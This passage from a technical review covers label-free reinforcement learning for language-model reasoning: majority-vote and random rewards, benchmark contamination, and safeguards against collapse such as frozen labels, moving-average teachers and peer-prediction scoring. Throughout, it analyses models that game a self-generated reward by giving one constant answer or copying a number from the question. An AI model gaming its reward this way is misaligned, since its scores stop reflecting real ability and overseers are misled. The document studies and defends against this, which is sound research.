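Zuo and colleagues also found that the trained models did better than the starting model's majority vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, the average accuracy of a single response after training was more than 20 points above the initial accuracy of a 16-response vote. Under the convergence theorem, training cannot raise accuracy above that of the initial vote, so something besides sharpening must have happened.

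Part of the explanation may be that the starting model often failed to give a usable answer. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, with these results:

| Difficulty level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per response before | Tokens per response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
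| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 783 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

Before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems than on those at levels 2, 3 and 4, and its responses to the easiest problems were the longest. It probably kept writing after it had solved them, and often reached the limit of 3,072 tokens or buried its answer in extra text. A lack of mathematical ability wouldn't produce this pattern. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on hard problems to a lack of prior knowledge, which is plausible, but the large gains on easy problems seem to come mostly from the model learning to stop. Unusable responses would also have made the initial majority vote less accurate than the model's mathematical ability allowed, so it is less surprising that the trained model beat that vote.

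### Three rewards on the same questions

Rahman and colleagues compared rewards from an answer key, majority voting and self-certainty on several models, using 1,024 training questions and otherwise the same settings. They describe results for the two intrinsic rewards in mathematics and science, but not for the graph puzzles from their other experiments.

Both intrinsic rewards, voting and self-certainty, mostly failed. Only the math-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains from voting, and it too collapsed after about 200 steps when trained on mathematics with self-certainty as the reward. Voting also failed for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the science questions, where accuracy fell after a sharp rise in reward.

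Self-certainty lasted somewhat longer in the runs by He and colleagues, completing one pass over DAPO without collapsing. The models and questions differed, but tuning seems the most likely cause. He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward separately, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained with self-certainty using the settings they used for the answer key. If tuning is the cause, the result is of limited use to a developer without labels, because choosing the best settings requires measuring accuracy.

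The same paper suggests that training on a few correct answers may work better than voting on a thousand questions. With true answers to only eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by the time its reward levelled off. A run on 2,048 problems with true answers had gained no more at that step. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8 points from eight answers but got worse when it voted on 1,024 questions. For a developer who wants to save on labelling, the realistic alternative to voting is often a small set of correct answers rather than a complete one.

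The researchers, however, drew the eight problems from a pool that they had filtered by difficulty using correct answers. In a later experiment in the same paper, which allowed responses of 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048, the same Llama model gained nothing from eight problems, so some of its earlier 10.8-point gain may have come from learning to finish within the shorter limit.

### Labels that stay wrong and labels that move

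The runs with an answer key treat the key as correct. Rahman and colleagues' runs with corrupted labels show how much error training can tolerate. Each false label was the model's most frequent wrong answer among 96 responses. This kind of noise is hard to train with because the model already produces the wrong answer that will be rewarded.

Most combinations of model and subject did about as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong as with correct labels. With half the labels wrong, Llama did worse in mathematics and science, and Qwen did worse on the graph puzzles, but Qwen's performance in mathematics and science held up even at 70%. Llama's training reward in mathematics followed nearly the same curve whatever the share of wrong labels, so Llama learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

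Majority voting can have a similar error rate. On AIME 2024, 63% of the initial TTRL labels were wrong, which is within the range that Qwen tolerated here. But majority labels change with the policy, while the corrupted labels are fixed. Suppose 1 is the correct answer to 2% of the training questions. With accurate, fixed labels, a policy that always answers 1 gets an average reward of 0.02. With 70% of the labels corrupted, a policy that solves every problem still gets 0.30, while the policy that always answers 1 gets only the small share of labels that happen to be 1. Under majority voting, always answering 1 gets an average reward of 1, because every label becomes 1.

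Fixed labels therefore remove the incentive for constant-answer collapse, but not the incentive for wrong-answer lock-in. A model can still memorise each wrong label, and with enough training it would get more reward by doing so than by solving the problems. Training in these experiments lasted 496 updates, or about 15 passes over the questions, which may have been too few for the Qwen models to memorise much.

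Majority voting also puts errors on different questions than random corruption does. Rahman and colleagues corrupted the labels of randomly chosen questions, so the remaining correct labels covered the full range of difficulty. A majority vote is wrong where the model favours a wrong answer, so it gives no correct labels on the problems the model could learn most from. An error rate of 30% is therefore probably more harmful when it comes from voting, even before the labels start to change during training.

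Qwen's tolerance of 70% label noise is less surprising given that about 600 of the 2,048 labels were still correct, and eight had been enough to improve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the experiment on small training sets. The model might also have improved without any correct labels.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones across runs. For the majority-vote run, the model generated the labels once before training, from 64 responses per question, and they stayed fixed. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4%.

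| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Containing a non-empty boxed expression | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards raised the score by 27.1 points, nearly as much as training on correct answers, but random rewards raised it by 21.4. The 5.7-point difference is a better estimate than the full gain of what the content of the votes contributed on this model and benchmark. The pattern was similar on AIME 2024, but the gains were smaller, with 15.3 points from true answers and about 10 from each of the random, incorrect and format rewards.

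The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. OLMo2-7B, from a family with open training data, gained 15.5 points when rewarded for correct answers, but stayed roughly the same or got worse with every other reward. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained about 7 points with the more informative rewards and declined with the others. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, whose effect was less consistent.

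Shao and colleagues also reran TTRL on ten models for 100 steps. It worked well on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did nothing for the others. This conflicts with the 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. Before training, Zuo and colleagues measured that model at 48.6%, and Shao and colleagues measured it at 36.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two starting scores are 60.5% and 41.6%. Because the teams' scores for the same models differ this much before training, differences of 10 or 15 points between papers mean very little.

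### Why a coin toss can help

If rewards are random, training is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of each response, so the changes should cancel on average. The June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* left open how random rewards could still have an effect. A later version attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the model generated the response.

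For example, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 or fall to 0.008 before the rule applies, so the limits are symmetrical. A token with probability 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. The rule therefore limits decreases in the probability of likely tokens but not increases. Under random rewards, this bias makes the model drift towards what it already tends to do.

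One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

More frequent use of code explains only part of the gain. With 65% of answers using code, the two accuracies combine to 49.4%, which matches the starting score. At 90%, they would combine to 57.6%, and at 100%, to 60.9%. If accuracy within each kind of answer had stayed constant, more code would have added only 8 to 11 of the 21 points gained.

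Other researchers doubt the clipping explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, lists two alternatives. One is that the model had already seen the benchmark. The other is that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards, while the clipping bias is too small to act as a signal. The review calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, which would make the effect similar to the sharpening described earlier.

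Clipping can't explain every gain from voting. Rahman and colleagues made exactly one update per batch, so the policy hadn't changed since sampling when they computed each update, and clipping had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still improved with the majority vote.

Random-reward gains may not be limited to Qwen either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 on coin-toss rewards. Two versions responded differently to identical rollouts and rewards, so the starting model mattered. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, the outcome depended sharply on whether a short instruction to solve a math problem accompanied the tokens. They conclude that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour that random updates then sometimes reinforce.

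### Benchmarks the model may have seen

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the main result. Random rewards and wrong majority labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. The paper attributes the difference to contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data probably included the benchmark.

In a completion test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. A model is very unlikely to do this without having seen the text. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark.

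Results on AIME 2025 support the same conclusion. Its questions are newer than the knowledge cutoffs of all the models that Shao and colleagues tested. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on this test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Contamination alone does not explain why a model that had memorised the answers would start at 49.4%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model switch from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Another possibility is that the evaluation prompt suppressed the model's ordinary performance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template, which wraps each question in conversation markers, substantially lowered the accuracy of the Qwen base models. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B only reached about the accuracy it had without the template,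 so much of the apparent gain was recovery from a bad prompt.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize the baselines in a series of reinforcement learning papers in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a standard prompt with worked examples, since such a prompt requires no training. If it doesn't, the paper has not shown that training improved reasoning.

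*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the coin-toss result, reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. If this means percentage points and the starting score was again 49.4%, the untrained model reached 68.8%. The table below shows the earlier results relative to that score.

| Reward | Final score | Gain over the default prompt | Gain over the better prompt |
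|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 78.5% | 29.1 | 9.7 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 7.7 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 2.0 |

The random reward loses nearly all of its benefit, while the majority vote keeps about 8 points. The evidence in general seems to show that voting teaches these models something a random reward doesn't, but that other rewards or a better prompt would have produced most of Qwen's headline improvement on MATH-500.

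The criticism also applies to training on answer keys, where 19 points of the 29-point gain disappear. It applies less to the comparisons between voting and labels, because a bad prompt lowers both scores and a contaminated benchmark inflates both. However, contamination makes voting look closer to an answer key than it would be on new questions, because a model that has memorised the answers will produce them as its majority vote.

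Some of the evidence for voting avoids these problems. Llama shows little sign of having memorised MATH-500. Rahman and colleagues trained a version of it on mathematical text and reasoning traces, and voting then improved its scores on several benchmarks. Results on non-Qwen models and on questions written after training deserve more weight than the far larger gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### One attempt or many

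All these scores measure pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model can improve its pass@1 just by more reliably giving correct answers that it could already produce. If it starts to solve questions that it could not solve before in any reasonable number of attempts, pass@k should rise at large $k$ too.

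*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made this comparison for models trained with verified answers, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem (small $k$), but training narrowed the range of problems they could solve. With enough attempts, the base models could also find valid reasoning. Shao and colleagues see their results as further support for the view that RLVR mostly brings out abilities from pre-training, at least with the compute that open projects use.

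Rahman and colleagues disagree in part. In most of their runs that trained on eight problems with true answers, pass@k rose for every $k$ up to 16, and they conclude that training did more than close the gap between pass@1 and pass@k. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@1 on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points and pass@16 by only 2.6, which looks like greater reliability. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose by 7.3 points and pass@16 by 16.7, which is five more of the 30 problems.

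But 16 attempts are too few to show whether training produced new solutions or only made rare ones more common. If training raises $p$ on a hard problem from 2% to 10%, pass@16 rises from 28% to 81%, even though the untrained model would have solved the problem 99% of the time with 256 attempts.

A reliable checker does not guarantee that the model learns the intended method. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used two combinatorial problems, activity scheduling and finding the longest increasing subsequence, each with a unique best solution that a program can check. Training improved the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics rather than new reasoning strategies.

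Majority-vote rewards and verifiable rewards probably both strengthen existing abilities more than they add new ones, but majority voting reinforces the most common answer, while verifiable rewards reinforce the correct one. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly 40% and 30% of the time, and the correct answer is its most common answer only on the first. Average pass@1 is 35%, and average pass@8 is 96%. If majority-vote training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, pass@1 rises to 50%, which looks like progress, but pass@8 falls to 50% because further attempts repeat the same answers. Training on correct answers could raise both measures to 100%.

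Training on correct answers differs most from majority voting when correct answers are rare. If a model finds the right answer in 1% of its responses, a group of eight responses contains at least one correct one about 8% of the time. An answer key rewards that response whenever it appears, so repeated passes over the problem can make correct responses more common. Under majority voting, the correct answer nearly always loses the vote, and training makes it even rarer.

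## Tests of safeguards that fix the labels or stop training early

A model can collapse to a constant answer only if the labels change as the model changes. Developers who want to keep the ordinary majority vote can stop training before the collapse, compute the labels once and store them, train only on easy questions, or take the votes from a copy of the model that is updated more slowly. Researchers have tried all four with some success, but mostly in short runs.

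### Early stopping

Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with their correct answers, and used accuracy on these problems to choose which checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to keep. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the chosen checkpoint was close to the best for each.

A second project shows how much the stopping point can matter. In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training problems with SRT. The best checkpoint, which they picked by hand using its accuracy, scored 79.2% on MATH-500. The final checkpoint scored 47.5%, below the untrained model's 61.5%.

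Early stopping requires some correct answers, but not many. With one response to each of 174 problems, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is too imprecise to locate the exact peak but more than precise enough to detect a collapse. However, Rahman and colleagues produced large gains in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by training on eight correct answers, so a developer with 174 might do better to train on most of them.

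Stopping early also leaves the cause of the collapse in place. The developer keeps what the model had learned by the peak but can't train it any further. On DAPO, the peak score was about 75% of the final score from training with an answer key. To stop early without labels, a developer could save checkpoints regularly and go back to one from before the sudden jump in reward and KL divergence. This would probably catch a model that starts giving the same answer to every question, but not a gradual decline.

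### Labels from the untrained model

In their second trial, Shafayat and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote on each problem before training, then trained the model on these votes as fixed labels. Training stayed stable, and the model reached about the same accuracy as with SRT. This method doesn't require known correct answers, and the voting only has to happen once.

They conclude that updating the labels during training may not bring much benefit and can contribute to instability. This is evidence against Zuo and colleagues' view that the method's main strength is that its labels improve during training.

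The policy can't change a stored label, just as it couldn't change the corrupted labels discussed earlier. This stops the feedback but also preserves any error in the label. Suppose the stored label for a question is 12, the correct answer is 7, and training on other questions has taught the model to answer 7 in 60% of its rollouts and 12 in 30%. The table shows the advantages under each kind of label.

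| Label | Advantage of 7 (correct) | Advantage of 12 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| New vote, which gives 7 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| Stored vote, which gives 12 | −0.65 | +1.53 |

The new vote would help the model finish correcting its error, while the stored vote pushes it back toward that error. A model that fitted the stored labels perfectly would match the original vote's accuracy on the training questions.

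The rollouts still have to be fresh, because many repeated updates on old rollouts can ruin the model. In an experiment by He and colleagues, accuracy fell to zero after such updates.

### Training on the easiest third

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that hard questions speed up collapse because the model finds it easier to become consistent than to learn to solve them. They therefore sampled 32 responses to each DAPO problem from the untrained model and kept the easiest third. They ranked the problems in two ways:

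- **By pass rate**, the fraction of responses that are correct. This requires an answer key for the whole dataset.
- **By majority share**, which requires no correct answers.

Questions where the model is confidently wrong have a pass rate near zero but a high majority share, so the first method removes them and the second keeps them.

Training on either subset caused no collapse in three passes and reached accuracy comparable to ordinary training with an answer key on all of DAPO, a better result than early stopping. Qwen3-14B-Base also remained stable on the same subsets, although the smaller model's responses had determined which problems counted as easy.

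However, the paper is inconsistent about what this shows. It says in a figure caption that easy questions prevent reward hacking, in the main text that they significantly delay it, and in an appendix that collapse could still happen with more training. The weaker claims seem right, because the runs on the easy subsets may have ended too soon to show a collapse. A third of DAPO is about 5,800 problems, so three passes at 16 problems per step take roughly 1,090 updates. On the MATH training set, which is also easier than DAPO, the same model collapsed only after about 1,500 updates.

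The smaller number of problems is unlikely to explain the stability, since He and colleagues saw reward hacking on random subsets of 512 to 16,384 problems. A run on a random third of DAPO would settle this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shafayat and colleagues favour the explanation that the reward on easy questions quickly comes close to 1, which leaves the model little to learn from. If they are right, this lack of signal protects the model from reward hacking but also limits what it can gain from further training.

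### How slowly a moving average follows the policy

Frozen labels never improve and ordinary votes change at every step. A compromise is to let a second model vote and have it follow the policy slowly. After each update, the algorithm sets the weights of this teacher, $\theta_{\text{teacher}}$, to

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

This is an exponential moving average. With $m = 0.99$, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each update. If one of the policy's weights jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the same weight in the teacher changes as follows.

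| Updates after the jump | Teacher's weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 69 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.63 |
| 230 | 0.90 |
| 459 | 0.99 |

If the policy's weight rose steadily instead, the teacher would trail about 100 updates behind. That delay is long compared with a sudden collapse but is only a tenth of a 1,000-update run. With $m = 0.9999$, the teacher would need about 6,900 updates to cover half the distance. These figures describe the weights, and the teacher's answers may change earlier or later than they suggest.

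### M-GRPO

Bai and colleagues' method, M-GRPO, uses such a teacher, which they call the momentum model. For each question, the policy and the momentum model both generate responses, and the most common answer among all their responses becomes the label. Only the policy's responses receive rewards and enter the update.

The teacher supplies a quarter of the pool. With 32 responses, it has 8 votes and the policy has 24. The teacher's votes can change the majority answer when the policy's responses are divided, but not when they all agree. If the policy answers 1 in all 24 of its responses, 1 wins even if all 8 of the teacher's responses give the same different answer.

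An optional filter removes unusually confident responses before the vote and the update. For each response, the algorithm calculates the entropy averaged over its tokens. It then finds the first and third quartiles of these values, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, and discards any response with an entropy below

$$Q_1 - 0.75\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

If the quartiles are 0.30 and 0.50, the threshold is 0.15. With normally distributed entropies, the filter would remove about 5% of responses, or one or two out of 32. Because the threshold is relative to the other responses to the same question, it drops when all of them become more confident. The filter can therefore remove outliers, but it can't prevent a general loss of entropy. However, Bai and colleagues report that entropy fell more gradually with their method than with SRT.

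They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH without labels, with these results in percent:

| Checkpoint | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 29.9 |
| SRT, best | 79.2 | 12.5 | 11.7 | 35.0 |
| SRT, final | 47.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 25.9 |
| M-GRPO, final | 79.7 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 37.7 |
| M-GRPO with filter, final | 79.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 35.5 |

The original table labels the fourth row as a second SRT result. The row is almost certainly M-GRPO's, because it matches the 7.43-point improvement on a coding benchmark reported for M-GRPO in the text. The text also gives M-GRPO a GPQA score of 40.09%, which appears nowhere in the tables.

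M-GRPO's final checkpoint is far better than SRT's final one but only slightly better than SRT's best. Its main benefit is that the developer doesn't need correct answers to find a good checkpoint. SRT's best result came from a run with 64 responses per question, while M-GRPO used 32. With 32, SRT peaked at 74.1% on MATH-500, so M-GRPO may have raised the peak too. The filter adds almost nothing on MATH-500, helps on AIME and hurts on GPQA.

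The kind of failure that M-GRPO prevented is less clear. The final SRT model still solved nearly half of MATH-500, so it had not collapsed to a constant answer. Bai and colleagues also reproduced SRT on two Qwen2.5 models and Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as its reward, on one of them. In these runs, the training reward rose and then crashed together with accuracy, whereas in Shafayat and colleagues' collapse the reward jumped. A falling majority-vote reward would mean that the model's answers had stopped agreeing, perhaps because training at a temperature of 1.1 had made the text less coherent. Alternatively, the plotted reward may have been accuracy against the true answers.

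The comparison with Intuitor is also indirect, because the stable M-GRPO runs used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, whereas the Intuitor run used Qwen2.5-3B. Bai and colleagues describe the problem as one of long training but don't state how many updates they made. M-GRPO outlasted SRT on the same data, but the results don't show that it would remain stable indefinitely.

### A teacher that does all the voting

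*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the labels from the policy more completely. In its Co-rewarding-II variant, a teacher generates eight responses per question, and their majority answer becomes the label. The policy generates another eight, which earn rewards for matching the label but don't count in the vote. The teacher is a moving average of the policy, and the average's coefficient rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. Another variant uses rephrased questions instead of a teacher.

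The teacher doubles the number of responses to generate, but it doesn't add another model to memory because it is also the reference model for the KL penalty.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a teacher that never changes. Using a fixed teacher is close to using frozen labels, except that the teacher votes again on every pass. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on about 14,100 DAPO problems.

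| Source of the labels | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 78.6 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 17.6 |
| Frozen teacher | 78.0 | 51.7 | 45.0 | 17.9 |
| Moving-average teacher | 80.6 | 54.4 | 49.8 | 19.7 |
| Answer key | 86.6 | 61.8 | 49.4 | 25.9 |

Across two models, two training sets and four mathematics benchmarks, the moving-average teacher did better than the frozen one in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other. Many of the differences are small, and there are only four pairs of training runs, but the pattern suggests that updating the labels has some value. Shafayat and colleagues saw no benefit from updating, possibly because their labels changed too fast. Freezing the teacher also freezes the reference model, which could affect the comparison, but with a penalty of only 0.001 this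 probably matters little.

The paper also emphasises a score of 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 87.2% for training with an answer key. This result deserves less weight because the model's low starting score on GSM8K must mostly reflect something other than mathematical ability, such as the format of its answers. Before training, the same model scored 27.8% on these grade-school problems but 72.4% on the much harder MATH-500.

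Ordinary majority voting, entropy and self-certainty rewards all collapsed in this setup, while Co-rewarding-II remained stable on both training sets. But the runs lasted only 170 to 330 updates, whereas He et al. kept ordinary majority voting from collapsing for about 1,000 steps through tuning alone. After 300 updates, the original model still accounts for about 22% of the teacher's weights, so these runs are too short to show whether the teacher would eventually collapse along with the policy.

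### Why a slow teacher can still drift

If the policy and the teacher both answer 1 to every question, every label is 1 and every response earns the full reward. The worst outcome of majority voting therefore still maximizes the reward, and a moving average only makes that outcome harder to reach.

A simple model, which comes from none of these papers, shows how much harder. Let $x$ be the policy's drift towards a constant answer and $y$ the teacher's, both small. Mistaken labels increase the policy's drift at a rate $g$ times the drift of whoever votes, and good labels reduce it at a rate $c$ times its own. When the teacher does all the voting,

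$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\,y - c\,x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (1-m)(x-y)$$

With ordinary voting, $x$ replaces $y$ in the first equation, so drift grows whenever $g$ is greater than $c$. Adding the teacher changes how fast drift grows but not this condition. With $g = 0.04$, $c = 0.01$ and $m = 0.99$, drift doubles every 23 updates under ordinary voting, every 30 if the teacher has a quarter of the vote, as in M-GRPO, and every 69 if only the teacher votes.

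Real votes respond less smoothly than in this model, because a rare answer usually loses and has no effect on the label. A slow teacher might also give the policy time to improve, which would lower $g$ or raise $c$. But a delay alone can't make an unstable process stable. Under the model, Co-rewarding-II should also protect much better than M-GRPO. A direct comparison over a few thousand updates could test this.

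Setting $m$ to 1 removes the feedback and brings back the problem of frozen labels. Co-rewarding-II raises $m$ toward 1 during training, so by the end, any error in the teacher is nearly permanent.

### Stronger penalties, larger batches and reference resets

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but leaves the labels unchanged. Shafayat and colleagues already had a penalty of 0.001 in place when they saw collapse. In tests by He and colleagues, a penalty of 0.005 slightly delayed collapse and produced small early gains, but it made training more variable. They think the policy oscillates because the reward and the penalty pull it in opposite directions, and they don't consider the benefit worth the extra memory.

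These penalties are weak. By the earlier calculation, a penalty of 0.04 might remove the advantage of giving a constant answer, but not the advantage of lock-in. A trial at that strength would be informative, especially if it also measured how much useful learning the penalty prevents.

Larger mini-batches help more. He et al. found training most stable when all 64 questions in a step went into a single update, but even their best-tuned run eventually collapsed.

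He and colleagues found that using more responses per question sped up collapse, while Bai and colleagues found that it slowed collapse down. The two groups used different models, questions and temperatures, and may have observed different failures. More responses didn't prevent collapse in either case, so developers can't rely on them as a safeguard.

Resetting the reference means periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy, which returns the KL penalty to zero. None of these four projects tested resets separately. The moving reference in Co-rewarding-II is a gradual form of resetting, but the same model also supplies the labels, so the results can't isolate the reference's effect.

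In theory, resetting the reference should make the problem worse. Only the penalty pulls the policy back towards its original answers, and each reset makes the drifted policy the new reference. In the earlier sharpening example with $\beta = 1$, the majority share stops at 0.64 if the reference is fixed but approaches 1 if it moves with the policy. Resets may be useful with an answer key, where a policy that has moved far from its starting point has often improved. With majority voting, a developer would first need some other evidence that the current policy is better than the old reference.

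## Tests of safeguards that change how agreement is counted

A slow teacher can delay a model's shift to a constant answer, but a model that gives one still earns the full reward. Several teams have therefore changed the reward itself by comparing answers to reworded questions, letting different models vote together, weighting the votes, or scoring the reasoning along with the answer. A constant answer can still earn the full reward under nearly all of these methods. More than a decade ago, researchers who study incentives designed a rule that gives a constant answer no reward, for use in paying people whose work nobody could check.

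### What a scoring rule can exclude

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, consider websites that ask crowds to label images, flag abusive content or grade one another's coursework. The site can't observe the right judgement or how much effort each person made. The simplest scheme, output agreement, scores people by how often they agree with someone else on the same question. Workers could all approve every image without looking and still get full marks, just as a language model can exploit majority voting by answering 1 to every problem.

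Peer prediction is the general name for rules that score people by comparing their reports with one another. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule uses several questions at once. It pays for agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement across different questions:

$$s = \mathbb{1}[a_i(x) = a_j(x)] - \mathbb{1}[a_i(x') = a_j(x'')]$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is person $i$'s answer to question $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ are two other questions, and each bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The table shows the results of applying the rule to pairs of rollouts from a language model, under the assumption that two randomly chosen problems have the same correct answer 2% of the time and the same first number 5% of the time.

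| Policy | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 to everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks a random number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Always gives the correct answer | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Always gives one wrong answer per question | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Repeats the first number in the question | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Giving the same answer to every question scores 1 − 1 = 0, but a consistent wrong answer that differs from question to question scores as high as the correct one. The rule therefore removes the incentive for constant-answer collapse but not for wrong-answer lock-in.

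The last row is more worrying. Suppose a model solves problems correctly 60% of the time and never makes the same error twice. Two of its rollouts agree 36% of the time, so solving the problems scores about 0.35, while copying the first number scores 0.95. A model that is no longer rewarded for a constant answer might find this kind of shortcut instead.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee covers questions with two possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to more answers with a rule called correlated agreement, which also gives credit for different answers that tend to occur together, such as neighbouring grades for the same essay. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the rule needs only two people and two questions, but the designer must know which pairs of answers are positively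 correlated. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that estimates these correlations from reports on many questions. For numerical answers in mathematics, exact matching is probably enough.

They prove that no equilibrium yields a higher reward than the truthful one, and that the truthful one yields a strictly higher reward than any strategy that ignores the question. However, "truthful" means reporting what one observed, so if everyone sincerely believes that the answer is 12, reporting 12 is truthful even if 12 is wrong.

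Using the rule in reinforcement learning takes some care, as the following calculation, which is not from any of these papers, shows. Suppose the answer 1 has spread to 10% of all rollouts in a batch. On one hard question, 3 of 32 rollouts answer 1 and the other 29 each give a different answer, so 1 wins the vote. A developer might keep the vote and subtract from each rollout's reward the frequency of its answer on other questions. Rollouts that answer 1 would then earn 0.90 and the others about 0. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, so any two reward levels with this 3-to-29 split produce the same pair of advantages. The rollouts that answer 1 get an advantage of +3.11 whether they earn 1 or 0.90, so the subtraction has no effect.

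The subtraction does work if the reward compares pairs of rollouts, as in the original rule. Each rollout that answers 1 agrees with 2 of the 31 others on the same question, or 6.5%, and with 10% of rollouts on other questions. Its score is the difference, −0.035, which is slightly less than the 0 that a unique answer gets, so training makes 1 less likely. But if every rollout already answers 1, that answer and any new one both score 0, so the pairwise rule could help prevent collapse but couldn't reverse it.

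No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with the cross-question subtraction, though the idea is simple enough that someone may have tried it. The closest is probably the work of Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They score an answer $A_s$ by how much it helps a separate language model, the expert, predict another participant's answer $A_t$ to the same question:

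$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

For each question, they paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 120,000 such pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. This recovered most of the truthfulness the model had lost in earlier malicious fine-tuning, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters.

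The subtracted term protects against a constant answer only if the expert already gives that answer a high probability. An expert that never learns about the collapse would give the answer 1 a low probability, and seeing one participant answer 1 would help it predict that the next participant will too. The constant answer would then earn a positive score. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem rules this out by assuming that the expert and the participants use the same joint distribution of answers. Their experiment doesn't test the feedback loop either, because they scored all the pairs before training.

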